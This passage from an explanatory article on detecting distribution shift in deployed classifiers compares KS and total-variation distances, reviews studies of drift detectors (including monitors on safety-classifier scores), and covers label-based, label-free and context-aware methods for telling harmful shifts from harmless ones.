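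This solves the problem of trivial differences, but it doesn't connect the distance with harm. In the table above, no tolerance on the KS distance could separate the shift to 10% from the shift to 40%. A small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss either. If the right answers for given inputs stay the same, the change in accuracy is at most the total variation distance,

$$|\text{accuracy}_P-\text{accuracy}_Q|\le \sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|,$$

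where A can be any set of inputs. The KS distance considers only sets of the form "all values up to x", so it can be much smaller. For the density 1 + 0.2cos(10πu) from the earlier example, the KS distance from a uniform distribution is 0.0064, but the total variation distance is 0.064. A classifier that was right only where inputs became rarer would lose 6.4 points of accuracy. That is a contrived case, but a new source that supplies 1% of the messages is not, and its KS distance can never exceed 0.01 even if the classifier gets every one of those messages wrong.

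A tolerance is therefore better than a p-value for a team with large samples, but the team has to choose it based on which past shifts did damage.

### Leong's study of safety classifiers

A safety classifier estimates the probability that a prompt to a chatbot is harmful. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) ran a KS test on the scores of four such classifiers: two small models, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two language models, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (9 billion).

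Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind. The monitor used the first 100 or 200 scores as a fixed reference and compared them with a moving window of the same size after every prompt. Leong took the largest KS distance from each of 50 streams without a shift and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those distances. The 800 runs covered five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. The table gives the average number of new prompts before a valid alarm.

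| Classifier | Rephrased harmful prompts | Mixed language | Long contexts | Public jailbreaks | Attack suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

The monitor made a valid detection in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), meaning that it raised an alarm after the shift and none on a paired stream that had no shift. In each of the other 106 runs, it raised an alarm before the shift, on the paired stream, or both, so none of these runs was a missed shift. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with windows of 100 and 45.6 with windows of 200.

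These alarms show little about whether the classifiers were failing. Most of the new prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so even a perfect classifier would give the two sets very different scores and set off the monitor at once. Leong states that the study measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of lost accuracy.

Some alarms also had causes other than the intended shift. Software cut every prompt to 1,000 characters, so 200 of the 300 long-context examples contained only the harmless text around the harmful passage. About 14% to 20% of the reviewed examples were refusals from the language model that was asked to rephrase the harmful prompts. Removing the refusals that Leong could identify made little difference to the delays.

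False-alarm rates on the paired streams ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa, although these streams shared prompts with the ones used to set the threshold. In a separate experiment with safe prompts from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The test correctly detected a change in the distribution of scores, but nothing harmful had happened. Setting the threshold on the mixed traffic instead lowered the rate to 2.6%.

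Leong also compared the KS monitor with a betting test. When both had 500 reference scores, the KS test was faster, taking 27.5 prompts on average against the betting test's 35.7. Leong therefore withdrew a claim from an earlier version of the study that the betting test was better at detecting weak shifts. That version had used 500 reference scores for the betting test and only 100 for the KS test.

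### The Window Dilemma

In *The Window Dilemma*, Brandon Gower-Winter, Misja Groen and Georg Krempl argue that drift detection is an ill-posed problem. A detector has only inputs collected over a stretch of time, not the distribution at any one moment. It divides those inputs into an older and a newer window, and the result depends on where it divides them.

Their example is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 whose mean climbs from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps, so the means at the start and end are 10 standard deviations apart. If the detector splits this period at its midpoint, the means of the two halves are only about 5 apart, and each half is more spread out than the distribution was at any moment. A later split represents the final distribution better but the initial one worse. If the climb is steady, the two means stay about 5 apart wherever the split falls.

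Alarms on real streams are hard to check because the streams seldom come with a record of when the distribution changed. Researchers therefore often judge a detector by whether a model that retrains after each alarm becomes more accurate. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this a fallacy, because retraining on recent data can help whether or not the alarm was correct. They point to earlier benchmarks in which detectors that raised more alarms tended to do better, up to a point.

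Their experiments covered 11 real or partly real streams with between 1,600 and 581,012 records. They combined two simple classifiers, naive Bayes and a decision tree that learns from one record at a time, with four detectors. DDM and ADWIN monitor the classifier's errors, while D3 and IBDD monitor the inputs. After each alarm, the classifier started learning from scratch. The alternatives included restarting classifiers and retraining random forests (large groups of decision trees) on a fixed schedule. The next table shows each method's median accuracy rank across the 11 streams, where lower is better.

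| Method | Naive Bayes | Single decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 17 | 13 |
| Restart on a schedule | 12 | 13 |
| DDM | 14 | 9 |
| ADWIN | 16 | 12 |
| D3, two versions | 15 and 9 | 10 and 9 |
| IBDD | 10 | 11 |

Random forests did much better. A forest that retrained regularly on all past data had a median rank of 3, and one that used only recent data had a rank of 4. Two forests that learned continuously, one with built-in drift detection and one without, ranked 2 and 3. When these two had to wait for labels and learn in batches like the others, one of the regularly retrained forests was the most accurate on every stream. The paper concludes that the choice of classifier often matters more than drift detection, and raises the question of what a detector is for if keeping the data and retraining works best.

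The same results also give some support for detectors, since every detector improved the median rank of both simple classifiers over having no detector. The forests' advantage comes from a better classifier, and the experiment didn't include a forest that retrains after alarms instead of on a schedule, so it can't show whether a detector would help a forest. It also didn't measure the computation used in retraining. On the electricity stream, retraining after every 50 records means training about 900 forests. The experiment used default settings throughout and included neither the KS nor the CvM test.

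More importantly, these methods received the correct label for every record. The shop has almost no labels, so it can't retrain on a schedule without paying people to sort messages. It uses an alarm to decide when that is worthwhile. The shop is also testing a clear hypothesis, that today's messages have the same distribution as the March messages. The result depends on the choice of March, but the shop chose that month because its staff had checked the classifier on those messages.

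The objection about checking alarms is stronger, since a p-value can't show which alarms are false. But the shop can investigate an alarm by reading messages or labelling some of them. Gower-Winter and colleagues write that their findings don't make drift detection pointless. They want detectors to report where and how a stream has changed, not just that it has.

### Labelling a few inputs after an alarm

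The most direct way to find out whether a shift is harmful is to label some of the new inputs. Suppose the classifier was wrong about 5% of messages in March. After an alarm, the shop's staff label 100 random new messages and treat the shift as harmful if they find at least ten errors. They would find that many 3% of the time if the error rate is still 5%, and 94% of the time if it has risen to 15%.

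Labeling a random sample of messages works less well when the shift affects few of them. If a tenth of the messages are of a new kind and the classifier gets half of those wrong, the overall error rate is 9.5%, and labeling 100 random messages reveals the problem only about half the time. If all the labeled messages were of the new kind, 20 would be enough to show about ten errors, compared with about one in 20 of the other messages.

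Rabanser and colleagues find such inputs with a classifier trained to distinguish new data from reference data. They label the inputs that the classifier is most confident are new, and compare the original model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on reference data. In their experiments, this approximated the true accuracy on the new data with a hundredth to a thousandth of the labels. They used this method to conclude that the unusual sixes were harmless. But the selected inputs are the most extreme, so accuracy on them can differ from accuracy on the whole window. They acknowledge that having someone available to supply correct labels is a strong assumption.

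The shop can also use a few labels to check a proposed correction. After the strike begins, it might estimate that the share of delivery messages has risen from 5% to 15%, and adjust the classifier's probabilities to match. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, treats the check as a bet. Each labelled message multiplies the bettor's wealth by the adjusted probability of the correct label divided by the original one. If the classifier originally gave a message a 40% chance of being about a delivery, the adjusted chance is 69%. The factor is 1.73 if the message is about a delivery and 0.52 if it isn't, which averages 1 under the original probabilities. When the wealth exceeds 20, the labels support the correction at the 0.05 level. Choi stresses that this doesn't measure the size of the shift, because a correction in the right direction but of the wrong size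 can also pass. The 0.05 level also depends on the original probabilities being accurate when nothing has changed.

### Tracking the error rate

If labels arrive regularly, a team can test for harm itself. Podkopaev and Ramdas replace the hypothesis that nothing has changed with the hypothesis that the error rate has risen by no more than a tolerance ε. Their procedure has three parts:

1. From labelled reference data, compute an upper limit U for the old error rate.
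2. After each new label or batch of labels, compute a lower limit L for the new error rate. This limit has to stay valid however often the program checks it.
3. Raise an alarm if L is greater than U + ε.

If the two limits each have an error probability of 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. An alarm raised for a harmless shift counts as false, however large the shift is.

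The reference data again restrict what the test can detect. With 1,000 labelled reference points, the upper limit in the simulation was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. If the tolerance is five points, the error rate must therefore rise by about 7.5 points before an eventual alarm is certain.

In one experiment, a network trained on clean handwritten digits was given distorted ones and tested for a ten-point rise in its error rate. Of the three distortions illustrated, which were blurring the digits, drawing a zigzag across them and moving them sideways, only moving them was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest change to a person. In another experiment, which added fog to photographs at three strengths, only the thickest fog consistently did more damage than the tolerance allowed. An ordinary two-sample test with enough images would be expected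 to detect the harmless distortions as well.

When the error rate can change over time, the test tracks its average since monitoring began, so after a long normal period a later increase raises the average only slowly. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 30 days and then jumps to 15%. The average takes another 30 days to reach 10%, so with a tolerance of five points, any alarm before then would be false. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step, as e-detectors do. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the same running average and also aims to shorten the delay.

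Seldon's *Alibi Detect v0.8.0* offers a simpler approach. It introduces CvM detectors for a model's accuracy or loss, on the grounds that they also respond to changes in variance that an average would hide. But a CvM test is two-sided, so it also raises an alarm when the model improves, and without a tolerance it will detect trivial changes in large samples.

### Looking for harm without labels

No method can identify every harmful shift from inputs alone, as the replacements desk example shows. Methods that don't use labels can still be designed to ignore harmless changes in the inputs.

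Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, apply the CvM change-point chart to a classifier's confidence in its predictions. They expect the chart not to raise an alarm for most changes that leave performance unaffected, which is an advantage here. But a model can be confidently wrong, so the chart can also miss changes that reduce accuracy. Leong cites work on safety classifiers in which a small change in the embeddings destroyed accuracy while confidence stayed high.

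Other methods measure how easily a model can be made to contradict its own predictions. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) does this for prior-fitted networks, which take a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of further rows without retraining. The method briefly trains the last part of the network to contradict its original predictions on the new batch while staying correct on a set of labelled normal rows. These aims conflict more when the batch is familiar, which keeps the error on the normal rows relatively high, so an unusually low error triggers an alarm.

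Across 14 datasets, the method matched or beat 15 alternatives on harmful shifts and had the best balance of results on harmless ones. The theory behind it is weaker, because the proof that the signal appears covers only extreme shifts, and the proof's condition held on none of the ten datasets where Nguyen and colleagues checked it. Their limit on false alarms doesn't cover the main comparison, because they used data they knew to be shifted to choose a training setting. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a related method with a proof that it resists raising alarms for harmless shifts, again under assumptions about how the data can change.

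### Allowing for expected changes

Many harmless alarms come from changes that the team already knows about. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) gives the example of a wildlife camera whose reference photographs cover day and night. A batch taken at night differs from the full reference set, so an ordinary test raises an alarm every night. The team wants an alarm if owls appear at noon but not if they appear at night, when they are expected.

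Their method compares the distribution of inputs given a context C, such as the time of day, instead of the overall distribution. It sets aside the contexts of about a quarter of the new inputs. For each of these contexts, it computes a version of MMD in which only inputs with similar contexts carry much weight. It then averages the results, so contexts that are common in the new data count most.

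For each context, the program estimates the probability that an input with that context belongs to the new sample. It then randomly reassigns the inputs to the two samples using those probabilities, so each sample keeps about the same mix of contexts. Ordinary shuffling would give the wrong p-value because it would mix night photographs into the daytime sample.

In simulations where only the mix of contexts changed, ordinary two-sample tests raised far too many false alarms, while this method kept close to the intended rate. Selecting reference inputs whose contexts match the new ones is simpler. This worked for a single numerical context, though with less power, but failed to control false alarms in an experiment with photographs, where the context was a model's predicted probabilities for six categories. Cobb and Van Looveren also found that their method detected a change within one or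 two of the six categories better than ordinary MMD did, because it ignored variation in the mix. The two methods were about equally good when three or more categories had changed.

The shop could use the day of the week as the context, which would prevent the Saturday alarms without a separate reference sample. It could also use the predicted category. A strike that only brought in more delivery messages of the usual kind would then cause no alarm, but messages that mentioned the strike could still cause one. The method can't detect shift within a context that is missing from the reference sample, such as the week before Christmas if the sample is from March. A change that the team has chosen to allow, such as a rise in the category on which the classifier does worst, can still be harmful.
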